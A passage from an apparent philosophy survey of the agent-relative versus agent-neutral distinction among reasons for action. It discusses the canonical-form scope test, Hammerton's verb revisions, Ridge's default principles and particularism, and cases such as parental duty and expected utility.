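| The act is x's contribution to charity (do it) | The act is a contribution to charity | Neutral |

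If we delete "x's" from the first row, Fred has as much reason to care for any other child as for Pia. Deleting it from the fourth row changes nothing, because the only lies Fred can refrain from telling are his own. Buckland calls the relativity in the first row object agent-relativity, because it concerns whom or what the agent's reason is about. He contrasts it with author agent-relativity, which concerns only who does the act, and denies that author agent-relativity makes a reason relative.

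The proposal works well for children and ambitions, but less well for promises. Fred can keep only his own promises, just as he can tell only his own lies, so deleting "x's" from the second row does not obviously lose anything either. Buckland says that a promise, like a child, is something its maker has created, and this may well be a relevant relation. But then the relation makes the reason relative, and the deletion check does not detect it.

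His verdict on killing also conflicts with the standard view that rule (1) is relative. Rule (9), which tells each agent to minimize her own killings, still seems relative on his test, since deleting "her own" turns it into rule (10). Buckland accepts that a neutral reason not to kill need not be a reason to minimize killings, so he gives up Parfit's idea that neutral reasons always supply a common aim.

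### Must a reason mention whoever has it?

Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts that any reason for action is neutral. He observes that every reason is a reason for someone to do something. If the fact that Nina is drowning is a reason for Fred to jump in, something about that fact should explain why it is a reason for Fred. Nothing seems to explain this unless the fact involves him, and in that case a full statement of the fact refers to him, so the reason is relative.

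He counts a reference to the agent as essential if no statement that leaves the agent out is logically equivalent to the original. The reference can be a name as well as a pronoun, so "a beer would make MR happy" states a relative reason for MR, and Ridge's objection from identical facts does not arise. But the definition has the strange consequence that "Nina is drowning" states a neutral reason for Fred and a relative reason for Nina. Likewise, everyone's reason under rule (8) to prevent disloyalty to the Supreme Leader would be neutral, except the Supreme Leader's own.

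Rønnow-Rasmussen considers several replies. One is that some reasons are not reasons for anyone in particular. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested the example of an overcrowded boat, where someone ought to get out but no particular person ought to. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that this is a reason for there to be someone who leaves, which is not a reason for action. Another reply is that everyone, including Fred, has reason to save Nina. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that Fred should save her because she is drowning, and that it doesn't matter how many other people have the same reason.

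Rønnow-Rasmussen's positive argument starts from the idea that people can have reason to do only what they are able to do. If so, a full description of Fred's reason to save Nina would mention that Fred can save her, and a full description of any other reason would likewise mention the person who has it. Ridge dismisses such references as trivial because they occur in all reasons. Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts that we might ignore a feature all reasons share when we sort them, but he insists that they would all still be relative.

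The reply he finds most promising comes from Dancy, who distinguishes favourers from enablers. A favourer counts in favour of an act, as the fact that I promised to do it does. An enabler, such as the fact that nobody forced me to promise or that I am able to do what I promised, only makes it possible for something else to count in favour. Fred's ability to swim could then be an enabler, which explains why Nina's drowning is a reason for him, while the reason itself is just that she is drowning. In *Subjunctive Facts and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Reason Distinction* (2010), Rønnow-Rasmussen also reports Douglas Portmore's suggestion that reasons are subjunctive facts, roughly facts about what would happen if someone acted, and says that this would end his own doubts if it were correct.

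He has two remaining worries about Dancy's distinction. First, it may reflect only what speakers want to emphasize when they explain a reason, so a person's ability could be an enabler in one conversation and a favourer in another. Second, besides the separate considerations for and against an act, there may be a complete reason made up of all the relevant facts at a given time. He compares it to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces are all the same shape, since no fact in it has a special role as an enabler. Fred's complete reason would include his ability to save Nina, so it would be relative.

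Even if this is right, it matters little for classifying rules such as the ten listed earlier. Rønnow-Rasmussen himself says that the complete reason at one time will not be the complete reason at any other time. But a rule picks out a consideration that counts in many situations, such as that someone is drowning or that she is one's own child. These considerations still differ in whether they mention the person who has the reason.

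## McNaughton and Rawling's scope test and Hammerton's repair

Tests that only look for pronouns have trouble with rule (4), because "their" in that rule refers to parents in general and not to the agent. To keep the two apart, McNaughton and Rawling (1991), in *Agent-relativity and the doing-happening distinction*, write every rule in a single pattern, the canonical form:

(x)(x must ensure that [...])

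Here "(x)" is the quantifier "for every agent x", and the square brackets contain a statement of what x must ensure. The brackets separate the content of the requirement from the agent who must meet it.

### The first six rules in canonical form

Hammerton writes the first six test rules in this form as follows. The arrow means "if … then", and E stands for "ensure".

- E1: (x)(x must ensure that [x does not kill innocent people])
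- E2: (x)(x must ensure that [(y)(y does not kill innocent people)])
- E3: (x)(x must ensure that [(y)(y is x's child → x cares for y)])
- E4: (x)(x must ensure that [(y)(z)(y is z's child → z cares for y)])
- E5: (x)(x must ensure that [x has maximal well-being])
- E6: (x)(x must ensure that [(y)(y has maximal well-being)])

E5 and E6 are his own attempts, since the only rule about maximizing or minimizing that McNaughton and Rawling discussed explicitly was rule (2).

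All six rules have an x before "must" because they apply to everyone. The test concerns only what is inside the brackets. A rule is agent-relative if and only if the brackets contain an x that the opening quantifier binds and that no rewording can eliminate. Otherwise, it is agent-neutral. Only E1, E3 and E5 contain such an x, so the test agrees with the standard classification.

Substituting Fred and then Hema for x shows why this tracks Parfit's idea of aims. The brackets in E3 first describe Fred caring for Fred's children and then Hema caring for Hema's, while the brackets in E4 describe the same state of affairs both times. E4 refers back to each parent through z. But a quantifier inside the brackets binds z, so z doesn't refer to the agent outside them, which is why the test classifies rule (4) correctly.

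Fixing the verb as "ensure" also removes the choice between "do" and "promote" that divided Skorupski and Broome. Broome noted that telling people to ensure the truth of a proposition has the same effect as telling them to promote an event. In canonical form, the principle that people should keep their promises requires x to ensure that [x keeps x's promises], so it is relative.

Some rules apply only under a condition, such as "whenever she is able to". The condition goes outside the brackets, so an x in it does not make the rule relative. Portmore (2001) argued in *McNaughton and Rawling on the Agent-relative/Agent-neutral Distinction* that the original form could not accommodate an important distinction between two types of conditional obligation. Placing conditions outside the brackets also raises the question of whether a relation like parenthood could go there.

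### When an x is eliminable

Anyone can add an unnecessary x to a neutral rule. Rule (2) could become:

(x)(x must ensure that [x ensures that (y)(y does not kill innocent people)])

This requires nothing more than E2 does, and E2 has no x in its brackets, so the extra x can be removed and rule (2) is still neutral. The x in E3 can't be removed without changing the rule. If we replace "x's child" with "a child", Fred has to care for every child, and if we replace both occurrences of x with z, we get rule (4).

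Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, quotes a definition by Portmore and takes it to match his own use of "ineliminable". By this definition, a statement p refers essentially to x if there is no statement q, with no reference to x, such that for every x the world in which x ensures q is the same as the world in which x ensures p. For E3, we might try "all parents care for their children" as q. But Fred can ensure that he cares for his daughter Pia while his neighbours neglect their son, so the two worlds can differ. "Fred cares for Pia" works for Fred but not for Hema. No other candidate works for everybody, so the reference to x is essential.

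Rule (2) has another, more troublesome translation: x must ensure that [x minimizes the killing of innocent people]. McNaughton and Rawling replied that the x inside the brackets can also be eliminated, because the sentence is equivalent to E2. Hammerton doubts this equivalence. If he is right and this translation is the accurate one, the test classifies rule (2) as agent-relative even though the rule gives everyone the same aim. The test therefore depends on accurate translation, which is the subject of Hammerton's objections.

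### Whose child, and who does the caring

E3 contains x twice. The x in "x's child" determines whom the rule concerns, and the x in "x cares for y" determines who has to do the caring. McNaughton and Rawling call the first kind of relativity object agent-relativity and the second author agent-relativity. "Parents should look after their own children" normally has both, but either can occur alone.

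| Inside the brackets | Relativity | What Fred must do |
|---|---|---|
| If y is x's child, x cares for y | Object and author | Look after Pia himself |
| If y is x's child, someone cares for y | Object only | See that somebody looks after Pia |
| x cares for some child | Author only | Look after a child himself, whichever child it is |
| If y is a child of z, z cares for y | Neither | See that all parents look after their own children |

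The object-only rule would let Fred hand Pia over to a devoted aunt permanently, while the combined rule would forbid this however well the aunt cared for her. Most people's view of parental duty probably lies between these, since it allows babysitters and schools but not a father who delegates everything. The author-only rule is odd as a rule about children, but rule (1) has the same structure, since it concerns killings by x, whoever the victim is.

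The scope test classes the first three rows as relative, because one ineliminable x is enough. Buckland thinks that only object relativity makes a reason relative. Ridge (2022), in *Notes to Reasons for Action*, calls the distinction "somewhat idiosyncratic" and sets it aside. But the distinction affects what people may delegate, and two relative rules can differ on that.

An English sentence about parents and their own children may also be agent-neutral, depending on the thought behind it. McNaughton and Rawling (1998), in *On Defending Deontology*, give the example of a woman who insures 73 Hatfield Street. If she does so simply because it is her house and she wants to protect it, her reason is agent-relative. If her reason rests ultimately on the thought that everyone should insure their own house, it is neutral. She should then leave her house uninsured, other things being equal, in the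 unlikely event that doing so would lead more people to insure theirs. Similarly, a mother's reason for caring for her son is neutral if she does so only because the world is better for such relationships.

### Why "ensure" is the wrong verb

McNaughton and Rawling accept that putting a rule into canonical form must not change its ethical content. Hammerton argues that it does change the content of two large groups of rules, those that simply forbid or require an act and those to maximize or minimize something.

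Rule (1) belongs to the first group. Suppose an assassin aims at the President's head and fires, expecting to kill him, but the President turns his head and the bullet misses. The assassin has not killed the President, so he has not broken rule (1). But he has not ensured that he did not kill the President, since he did his best to kill him. He breaks E1 and obeys rule (1), so they are different rules.

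Hammerton's other example is Napoleon, who died in 1821. No one alive today has killed Napoleon, but no one alive today has ensured that they didn't, because nothing they have done or not done made their killing him any more or less likely. The assassin example already refutes the translation, but the Napoleon example matters more for finding a better verb.

In his thesis, Hammerton considers two ways to save E1. A defender could say that E1 correctly translates a related rule, that each agent must ensure that she does not kill innocent people, and that the best moral theories will contain this rule instead of rule (1). Or the defender could add a general principle that whoever must do something must also ensure that she does it. Rule (1) would then imply the related rule and be classified the same way. Hammerton rejects both proposals because they take sides on controversial moral questions,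 and philosophers with opposed theories need to share a definition. He adds that the general principle would explain the relativity of rule (1) only through a different rule.

His case against E2 is the Super Crime-Fighter. Clark Kent spends his days stopping murderers, but sometimes supervillains strike in two places at once and he can reach only one, so he goes where he can prevent the most killings. Suppose he saves three people in one city while a villain kills one in another. He has minimized the killing of innocent people, as rule (2) requires, but he has broken E2 because he has not ensured that nobody kills an innocent person.

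McNaughton and Rawling can reply that Clark obeys E2 once we write it out in full, because he did his best. They had explained that "x must ensure that" is short for "x must ensure, to the best of x's abilities, that", and that the duty holds only if no weightier duty conflicts.

Hammerton takes up a problem that Skorupski had already found with this clause, which is that no single reading of "best" captures both rule (1) and rule (2). If "best" only excuses Clark from preventing killings that he cannot prevent, the clause does not require him to save the three instead of the one, but rule (2) does. If it requires him to come as close as he can to a world without such killings, the clause captures rule (2). But McNaughton and Rawling attach the clause to every rule, so rule (1) then becomes rule (9), which requires each agent to come as close as she can to never killing. Rule (9) can require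 Hema to kill one person to keep herself from killing more, which rule (1) never does.

Even on the strong reading, someone can comply with rule (2) without ensuring that killings are minimized, because people can minimize something by accident. Lex Luthor might set out to kill innocent people but miscalculate and act in the way that leads to the fewest killings.

### Letting the verb vary

Hammerton keeps McNaughton and Rawling's idea that the distinction shows up in the content of a rule, but gives up the idea that one verb fits all rules. For rule (1) he needs a verb that makes "x {verb} that x does not kill" true in exactly the cases where x does not kill. "Make it the case that" works for the assassin, who accidentally made it the case that he missed by firing at that exact moment. But it fails for Napoleon, because it implies that people living now have done something to cause their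 not killing him. "Bring it about that" and "see to it that" fail for the same reason.

Hammerton settles on "act such that", by which he means roughly that x's acts and omissions, given how the world is, are consistent with the statement in the brackets. The assassin acted such that he did not kill the President. Everyone alive trivially acts such that they do not kill Napoleon, since anything they do is consistent with not killing him. Hammerton says he can stipulate a verb with this meaning if others understand the phrase differently.

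For rules about maximizing, Hammerton uses "bring it about, to the greatest degree that x can, that". Clark does this when he saves the three, and Luthor does it unintentionally. Hammerton keeps "ensure" in rules (4) and (8), which already contain it.

In the new definition, a requirement written in the form "(x)(x must {verb} that [...])" is agent-relative if and only if the brackets contain an ineliminable x that the opening quantifier binds. Otherwise it is agent-neutral. The table applies this definition to all ten rules and abbreviates the longer phrase as "bring about".

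| Rule | Verb | Inside the brackets | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | act such that | x does not kill innocent people | Relative |
| (2) | bring about | there is minimal killing of innocent people | Neutral |
| (3) | act such that | if y is x's child, x cares for y | Relative |
| (4) | ensure | if y is a child of z, z cares for y | Neutral |
| (5) | bring about | there is maximal well-being in x's life | Relative |
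| (6) | bring about | there is maximal well-being in the world | Neutral |
| (7) | bring about | if y is x's friend, there is maximal well-being in y's life | Relative |
| (8) | ensure | y is not disloyal to the Supreme Leader | Neutral |
| (9) | bring about | x does not violate rule (1) | Relative |
| (10) | bring about | y does not violate rule (1) | Neutral |

The resulting classification matches the standard one, and the assassin, Napoleon and Clark Kent counterexamples don't work against any of the translations. Hammerton also thinks that the bracketed content can be used to answer Schroeder's scepticism about the distinction.

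The test takes a slightly different form for permissions. McNaughton and Rawling treat a permission as an exception to a requirement, and Hammerton adapts their proposal by checking whether x appears in the exception's condition. Suppose that people need not maximize general well-being when this would seriously damage their own interests or projects. The exception refers to x's interests, so the permission is relative. If the exception covered damage to the Supreme Leader's interests instead, the permission would be neutral. Hammerton also classifies an exception for cases where maximizing well-being would require x to kill an innocent person as relative, and one for cases where it would result in anyone killing an innocent person as neutral.

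On his account, a theory is neutral only if all its rules are. One relative rule makes the theory relative, even if the theory also contains a neutral duty to help others. He justifies this lopsided definition by saying that nearly everyone accepts some neutral rules, and that the dispute is about whether to add relative ones.

### Does the verb decide the answer?

Hammerton chooses a verb for each rule separately, but the verb does not determine whether the rule is relative or neutral. In the table, "act such that" occurs only with relative rules, "ensure" only with neutral ones, and "bring about" equally often with both. Swapping the verbs, however, does not change any rule's classification. E3 has "ensure" and is relative. "Each agent must act such that all parents care for their children" is a strange rule, since everyone would break it whenever some parent far away neglected a child,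 but it is neutral because it has no x in its brackets. Ridge describes Hammerton's account as a distinction between direct rules for conduct, with "act such that", and indirect ones, with "bring it about that". That distinction is real, but it differs from the one between relative and neutral rules, because rules (5), (7) and (9) are both indirect and relative.

The verbs cause a less obvious difficulty through the word "ineliminable". An x is eliminable if some wording without it expresses the same rule, so we need to know when two wordings express the same rule. Hammerton's practice suggests that they express different rules if there could be a case, however rare, in which somebody obeys one and breaks the other. For example, if Nina happened to be everybody's only friend, rule (7) would require the same acts as "each agent must maximize Nina's well-being", but people could make other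 friends, so these are two rules.

The two rules can also seem to differ on when someone does wrong. In a case Hammerton once found worrying, a bride who has promised to be at her wedding at midday boards a plane at 11:30 to escape it. Under a rule against breaking promises, she seems to do wrong at midday, but under a rule to act such that she does not break promises, she seems to do wrong at 11:30, when she makes it impossible to keep hers. Hammerton solves this by indexing the second rule to times, so that at each moment she must act such that she does not break a promise at that moment. She then does wrong at midday under both rules.

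This standard is reasonable, but it makes the choice of permitted verbs important. Hammerton requires the verb to take a statement as its object and the translation to be accurate, and he allows stipulated verbs. Consider the verb "refrain from bringing it about". Suppose for the sake of argument that to kill someone is simply to bring about their death. Then we can write rule (1) as:

(x)(x must refrain from bringing it about that [an innocent person dies])

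This version still forbids Hema to kill one innocent person to stop someone else from killing two, because if she refuses, the other killer brings about the two deaths and she does not. It agrees with rule (1) in every case, yet its brackets contain no x. The x in the earlier version can therefore be eliminated, and rule (1) is neutral after all. Someone may object that some ways of bringing about a death are not killings, but we could stipulate a verb that fits killing more closely.

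In a note to his reply, Skorupski says that McNaughton and Rawling would have to guard against this sort of rewording by showing that a rule such as the one against lying cannot be stated in neutral form. He offers a neutral statement of it: if it is wrong to tell lies and y is a lie, x has reason not to do y. McNaughton and Rawling could rule out such statements by insisting on the word "ensure", but Hammerton has given up that defence.

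He could require the bracketed statement to describe the rule's goal, so that when people comply, the statement is true, or as close to true as they can make it. All three of his verbs meet this requirement. "Refrain from bringing it about" does not, because Hema can comply perfectly while other people go on killing. With this restriction, the brackets for rule (1) have to mention x's own killing, so the rule is relative again.

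But the state of affairs that a rule is directed at is very close to what Parfit called an aim. Hammerton says that we can regard the bracketed content, metaphorically, as what the rule aims at, and he counts it in favour of his definition that it makes sense of Parfit's idea. If we also need Parfit's idea to decide which verbs to allow, the definition makes talk of aims more precise but doesn't replace it. Someone who, like Skorupski, doubts that a neutral reason has to supply a common aim can accept every step of the formal method and still reject the restriction.

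## Ridge's test: hedged principles and non-trivial reference to the agent

The scope test starts from rules that hold for everyone, so it doesn't help philosophers who doubt that reasons come from rules. Schroeder (2007) remarks in *a matter of principle* that McNaughton and Rawling's way of drawing the distinction works only on something like the view that nothing is wrong unless some kinds of act are wrong in themselves, whatever the circumstances. Moral particularists reject that view. They can use Pettit's test, but it fails for anyone who thinks that reasons are facts and that no facts are irreducibly indexical. Ridge revises Nagel's test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy so that both groups can use it.

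### What particularists deny

In *Particular Reasons*, Berker describes particularism as the view that no finite set of exceptionless principles could capture every truth about right and wrong. On this view, people have to judge in each situation which features matter and how they combine.

This goes further than denying that promise-breaking is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes an absolute principle, on which every broken promise is wrong overall, from a contributory one, on which breaking a promise always counts against an act but other features may outweigh this. Nagel's principles are contributory, since they supply only prima facie reasons. Particularists reject contributory principles too, because they think a feature that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, a view known as holism.

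Someone who disagrees can include the missing condition in the reason. If Nina's pleasure is no reason to act when she would be enjoying another person's misfortune, then perhaps the reason was always that the act would give her *innocent* pleasure. Particularists think this distorts ordinary cases, where the pleasure is the reason and its innocence is only a background condition.

Parfit's test for reasons also gives particularists a useless result. Suppose Fred and Hema could each please Nina by singing, but Nina would enjoy Hema's singing only because she likes to see Hema humiliated. Fred has a reason to sing and Hema does not. Fred's reason has nothing special to do with Fred, but it is agent-relative by Parfit's test because Hema does not share it, even though she could achieve the same end. If every reason could be cancelled in this way, every reason would be agent-relative by this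 test.

Holism does not rule out principles. As Schroeder points out, an exceptionless generalization could sort all possible cases by whether a feature is a reason for an act, a reason against it, or neither. He thinks Dancy really opposes a theory about explanation, on which every reason derives from some feature that is a reason in its own right. If so, Ridge can offer particularists a principle as long as it doesn't commit them to that theory.

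### Default principles

Ridge takes his principles from earlier work with Sean McKeever. They allow for two kinds of background condition:

- A defeater is a feature that stops some consideration from being a reason. The fact that a kiss on the cheek would please a father is a reason for his son to give him one. The fact that a film of a real murder would please someone may be no reason to watch it, because the sadism of the pleasure is a defeater.
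- An enabler, in Dancy's sense, is a feature that lets some other consideration be a reason, as the ability to do an act does.

A principle could list all the defeaters, but a particularist will doubt that anyone could finish the list. Ridge instead refers to them all at once with the phrase "no other feature of the situation". He calls the result a default principle, and his main example concerns pleasure:

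(P) For any agent p, act x and fact F, if F is the fact that p's doing x would promote pleasure, and no other feature of the situation explains F's failing to be a reason, then F is a reason for p to do x.

His second example differs only in whose pleasure it is:

(P*) For any agent p, act x and fact F, if F is the fact that p's doing x would promote p's own pleasure, and no other feature of the situation explains F's failing to be a reason, then F is a reason for p to do x.

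P covers Fred and Hema's case without an exception. Hema's singing would promote pleasure, but her humiliation explains why this is not a reason for her to sing. A particularist can accept P because it allows for indefinitely many kinds of reason and defeater. P is also consistent with Dancy's official position, since he denies only that moral thought depends on a supply of principles.

Ridge then applies Nagel's test to the part of the principle that states F. The variable p occurs there in both examples, in the phrase "p's doing x". If that were enough, every reason would be agent-relative, because a person can have reason to do only what is possible for that person. Hema cannot have a reason to perform Fred's singing. This is the reference to the agent that Ridge dismisses as trivial, so he doesn't count it. A reason is agent-relative, on his definition, if the default principle behind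 it contains a non-trivial free p in the statement of F. P* does, because the pleasure has to be p's, and P does not. The definition therefore passes the test that Ridge sets for any account of the distinction, that it should classify an egoist's reasons as relative and a utilitarian's as neutral without controversy. (A principle about *expected* utility is a surprise, because the expectations are the agent's.)

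Like Nagel's test, Ridge's avoids the identical-facts objection to Pettit, because the classification depends on whether the variable appears in the principle. But one fact can fall under two principles. MR's beer would promote pleasure and MR's own pleasure, so it satisfies both P and P*. A utilitarian who accepts P presumably has to accept P* too, since anyone who promotes her own pleasure promotes pleasure. Her reason is neutral because P is the basic principle and P* follows from it. As with Nagel's test, we have to know which principle is basic before we can classify the reason.

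In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen has a more general complaint about principles of this shape. Consider the principle that an act's being a lie counts against it unless something stops it from counting. Some people think there is no reason at all not to lie in the board game Diplomacy, which is no fun unless the players lie freely. The hedge allows for this exception, but it doesn't explain it or help anyone recognize the next one. Väyrynen thinks a principle should refer to whatever makes an act's being a lie a reason against it, which might be that lies undermine trust, or that the speaker owes the listener the truth.

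This is a good objection to default principles as a guide to conduct, but to classify a reason, Ridge needs only a correct statement of F and some assurance that the principle is not empty. Väyrynen's proposal would make classification harder. "Lies undermine trust" mentions nobody in particular, but "the speaker owes the listener the truth" refers to the person who would be lying. If the principle included such explanations, the same reason not to lie could be agent-neutral on one theory and agent-relative on the other.

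### Are default principles all true by their form?

The vacuity objection is that a default principle cannot be false, because its escape clause is so wide. Ridge illustrates it with an absurd principle about leap years:

(LY) For any act x, if x would take place in a leap year, no other feature of the situation explains why this is not a moral reason against x, and the case in favour of x does not explain why x is permissible anyway, then x is wrong because it would take place in a leap year.

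LY ought to be false. The objection runs as follows.

1. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only if there is a possible case where A is true and B is false.
2. The "then" part of LY is false of every act, because the calendar never makes anything wrong. So LY is false if its "if" part is true of even one act.
3. Whenever a fact is not a moral reason, something explains why not. Even if morality depended on God's arbitrary will, God's will would explain it.
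4. So the condition that no other feature of the situation explains this is never met.
5. The "if" part of LY is therefore never true, and LY has no counterexample.

The same reasoning would make every default principle true, however silly the consideration in it.

Ridge accepts step 3 but denies that step 4 follows. By a feature of the situation he means a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise. Necessary facts hold in all situations, so they are not features of any particular one. A necessary fact presumably explains why leap years are irrelevant. It might be that the date of an act could never be a moral reason or, more controversially, that a fact can be a moral reason only if it bears on welfare or on treating people with respect. Since no contingent feature explains the irrelevance, the condition in step 4 is met and LY is false, which is the correct result. In the murder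 film case, the viewer's pleasure might not have been sadistic, so its being sadistic is a feature of the situation.

This reply assumes that the leap-year fact could never be a reason. If it were a reason in some situations, some contingent difference would explain why it was not a reason in all the others, and LY would be true again. In his notes to the article, Ridge says that he and McKeever defended the assumption at length in 2006. But particularists may well not accept it. In *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007), McKeever and Ridge themselves call particularism "extremely ecumenical" about what might count as a reason.

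For a particularist who thinks that anything might be a reason in some situation, P and P* are both true simply because pleasure sometimes matters and sometimes doesn't. Neither is more basic than the other, so they can't settle whether MR's reason to have the beer is relative. This particularist would have to ask which consideration gives MR the reason, much as Pettit does. Particularists can use Ridge's test, then, but only if they agree that some facts could never be reasons.

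### Universal principles and proper names

Egoism is a universal principle, but it is not agent-neutral. Ridge adds that a principle can fail to be agent-neutral even if it meets Nagel's stronger standard of universality, which requires a reason in one case to be a reason in every case. Ridge suggests that attempts to derive neutrality from universality, such as R. M. Hare's, have encouraged people to confuse the two.

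Generality is also a separate matter. A principle is general if it contains no proper names and no other expressions that pick out the same individual in every possible situation. All four combinations occur:

| | Agent-neutral | Agent-relative |
|---|---|---|
| General | That an act would promote pleasure is a reason to do it. | That an act would promote the agent's own pleasure is a reason to do it. |
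| Not general | That God commands an act is a reason to do it. | That God commands each person to follow her own conscience is a reason for her to follow it. |

The right-hand principle in the bottom row is relative because of "her own conscience", which may direct Fred and Hema to do different things. Mentioning God doesn't make it relative, since the left-hand principle mentions God too.

Rule (8) on Hammerton's list, which requires everyone to prevent disloyalty to the Supreme Leader, belongs in the bottom left cell if "the Supreme Leader" works as a name, say for Otto. In Ridge's format, F is then the fact that p's doing x would prevent disloyalty to Otto, and the only reference to p is the trivial one, to the person doing x. The reason is therefore neutral for everyone, including Otto. If the phrase means whoever holds the office, the rule becomes general but remains neutral, since the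 holder is the same person no matter who acts. The rule would become relative if it required each agent to prevent disloyalty to *her own* leader, and different agents had different leaders.

### Neutral reasons that other people need not promote

In Ridge's view, the most common mistake about agent-neutral reasons is to equate them with "essentially shared" ones. A reason is essentially shared if, whenever it is a reason for one person to do something, it is equally a reason for anyone to promote that person's doing it. If Fred's reason to take a walk is essentially shared, Hema has just as much reason to get him to take it. Two people may both have reason to swim because each would enjoy it, but their reasons are not shared in this technical sense if neither has any reason to help the other swim.

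Nagel assumed that every reason is a reason to promote some state of affairs and that nothing can cancel a reason. If both assumptions hold, the neutral reasons are exactly the essentially shared ones. Ridge objects that if every reason is stated in terms of promotion, we cannot say that everyone has a neutral reason to do something but no reason to promote its being done. He finds that even Korsgaard, who criticizes Nagel on this point, sometimes describes reasons without a free agent variable as common property, which amounts to calling them essentially shared.

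Ridge's counterexample is a principle about assault: the fact that an act would be a violent assault on someone is a reason not to do it, unless another feature of the situation explains why it isn't. The principle mentions no particular agent, except trivially, so he classifies the reason as neutral. But it does not follow that Hema has any reason to reduce the number of assaults, whether committed by others or by her in the future. She may well have such a reason, but it would come from another principle and might be weaker.

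Most philosophers would instead classify a rule like this as agent-relative. Hammerton's rule (1), against killing innocent people, has the same structure and is agent-relative on his definition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts deontology as agent-relative on both of the accounts it considers. Ridge himself says this view of constraints is close to an orthodoxy, and his notes name only Eric Mack as a dissenter.

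The disagreement is about what makes a reference to the agent trivial. In P, it doesn't matter who promotes the pleasure. If we change "p's doing x" to "someone's doing x", so that p has reason to help bring about anyone's pleasure-promoting acts, a utilitarian loses nothing. If we make the same change to the assault principle, Hema acquires a reason to prevent assaults by anybody, which the original principle did not give her. A stricter reader could therefore say that a reference is trivial only if removing it would leave everyone's reasons as they were. By that standard, which is close to what McNaughton and Rawling mean by "eliminable", the assault principle is relative.

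Ridge can reply that a reason not to commit assaults and a reason to prevent them differ in what they are reasons *for*. The consideration is the same in both cases, namely that the act would be an assault, and he classifies reasons by the consideration. This reply is consistent, but like Buckland's verdict on killing, it gives up the idea that neutral reasons always supply a common aim.

Someone who uses the stricter definition should accept Ridge's verdict as a claim about the consideration but reject it as a claim about aims. Lerm (2013), in *The agent-relative/agent-neutral distinction*, similarly argues that philosophers use the two labels in two senses and should state which they mean each time. On Ridge's definition, a proof that there are no agent-relative reasons would not refute the prohibition on assault, but on the stricter definition it would refute both that prohibition and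 egoism.

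## Cases that strain every test

Hammerton's ten rules are clear cases that a good test should sort correctly. Some other rules are just as easy to state, but different tests classify them differently, or in ways that seem wrong. This section compares four tests on these other rules: Parfit's common aims, Nagel's free variable (with Ridge's revision of it), Pettit's back-reference and the scope test.

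### Moving the relation outside the brackets

Someone could write a parent's duty like this:

(x)(y)(if y is x's child, x must ensure that [someone cares for y])

Suppose Hema has a son, Omar. Fred must see that somebody looks after Pia, and Hema must see that somebody looks after Omar, so the rule gives them different aims. Yet the rule's brackets contain no x, so the scope test, read literally, classifies it as neutral.

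The obvious reply is that this rule is not in canonical form, which has only one quantifier before "x must". To apply the test, we first have to put the condition back inside:

(x)(x must ensure that [(y)(if y is x's child, someone cares for y)])

The rule now has an x in the brackets, so it is relative. But the inside and outside versions are different rules. Suppose "child" is meant in the legal sense, and Fred can sign away his parental rights tonight to a couple who he knows will neglect Pia. If he signs, Pia stops being his child tomorrow. "If Pia is Fred's child, someone cares for her" then becomes trivially true, so he has complied with the inside version. He has broken the outside version, because Pia is his child tonight and he has not ensured that anyone will care for her. The outside version is surely closer to what fathers owe their children.

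Hammerton has the same reason for keeping conditions about ability outside the brackets. If people only had to ensure that [if they are able to help, they help], they could get out of an inconvenient duty by making themselves unable to help.

Portmore raised the general problem in 2001, objecting that McNaughton and Rawling had overlooked a class of conditional duties in which the condition falls outside the scope of "must". He proposed a revised form to include them. McNaughton and Rawling (2009) replied briefly in *Conditional and Conditioned Reasons*, first printed in 2002. They agree that some true statements with the condition outside the scope of "must" are not equivalent to any statement of the other form they consider. In a note, they explain that such a condition can contain a lot. We might describe some of its contents as reasons and others as background conditions, and where we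 draw the line may depend on who is asking.

So some conditions have to go outside the brackets, but an x in such a condition should not always make a rule relative. If it did, "Whenever x is able to, x must ensure that all parents care for their children" would be relative merely because it excuses people who cannot help. The note suggests separating the cases by whether the condition states a reason. That Pia is Fred's child is a reason, while his ability to help is only background. But if the line between reasons and background depends on who is asking, the classification of the parental rule may depend on that too.

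Adding a date would help in Fred's case. If x must ensure that [someone cares for everyone who is x's child tonight], Fred cannot comply by signing, and x appears inside the brackets again. But McNaughton and Rawling's concession implies that such a fix will not always be available.

The puzzle is worse for rule (1), which is equivalent to the following:

(x)(y)(if y is the same person as x, x must act such that [y does not kill innocent people])

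Nobody can stop being the same person as himself, so there is no way out like Fred's, and the two versions agree in every case. If conditions of this sort may stand outside the brackets, we can eliminate every x inside them, and every rule is neutral. The scope test therefore needs a restriction, perhaps that we choose an agent before looking at the brackets. We put Fred in place of x, work out whom y then stands for, and check whether the brackets describe the same state of affairs as they do for Hema. This makes rule (1) and the parental rule relative again, while the rule with the ability condition stays neutral. But the restricted test is very close to asking, as Parfit did, whether Fred and Hema have the same aim.

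Nagel's 1970 formula handles the case better. The whole condition comes before "p has reason to promote A", so Fred's reason is relative whether we write "if A would benefit p's child" or "if y is p's child and A would benefit y", since both contain a free p. Pettit's test also makes the reason relative, as long as the reason is that Pia is Fred's child. Ridge's version is less secure, because it applies only to the statement of the fact that is the reason. Someone could say that this fact is just that Fred's act would help Pia, and that his being her father is an enabler. Fred's reason would then be neutral.

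A condition can also restrict who has a duty without changing what the duty is. Suppose that every doctor must ensure that [epidemics end quickly]. All doctors have the same aim, but other people do not have the duty. Whether the duty is neutral or relative depends on why doctors have it, which the rule does not state. If they have it only because everyone has reason to want epidemics to end and doctors are usually best placed to end them, it derives from a neutral principle, as the surgeon's reason to pick up the scalpel does. If they have it simply because they are doctors, a rich layman who could do as much to end an epidemic would not have it, and it is relative by Parfit's test for reasons.

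### Whose expectations?

Utilitarianism is the usual example of a neutral theory. But people rarely know what will happen, so many utilitarians say that we should maximize *expected* happiness, which is the sum of the happiness in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose Fred and Hema sit on a committee with one donation to spend. Water filters would help 100 people if they work and nobody if they don't, while bed nets would certainly help 50. On Fred's evidence, the filters have an 80 per cent chance of working, so the expected number of people helped is 80. Hema has read a later trial and puts the chance at 30 per cent, so her expected number is 30. The principle requires Fred to vote for the filters and Hema to vote for the nets.

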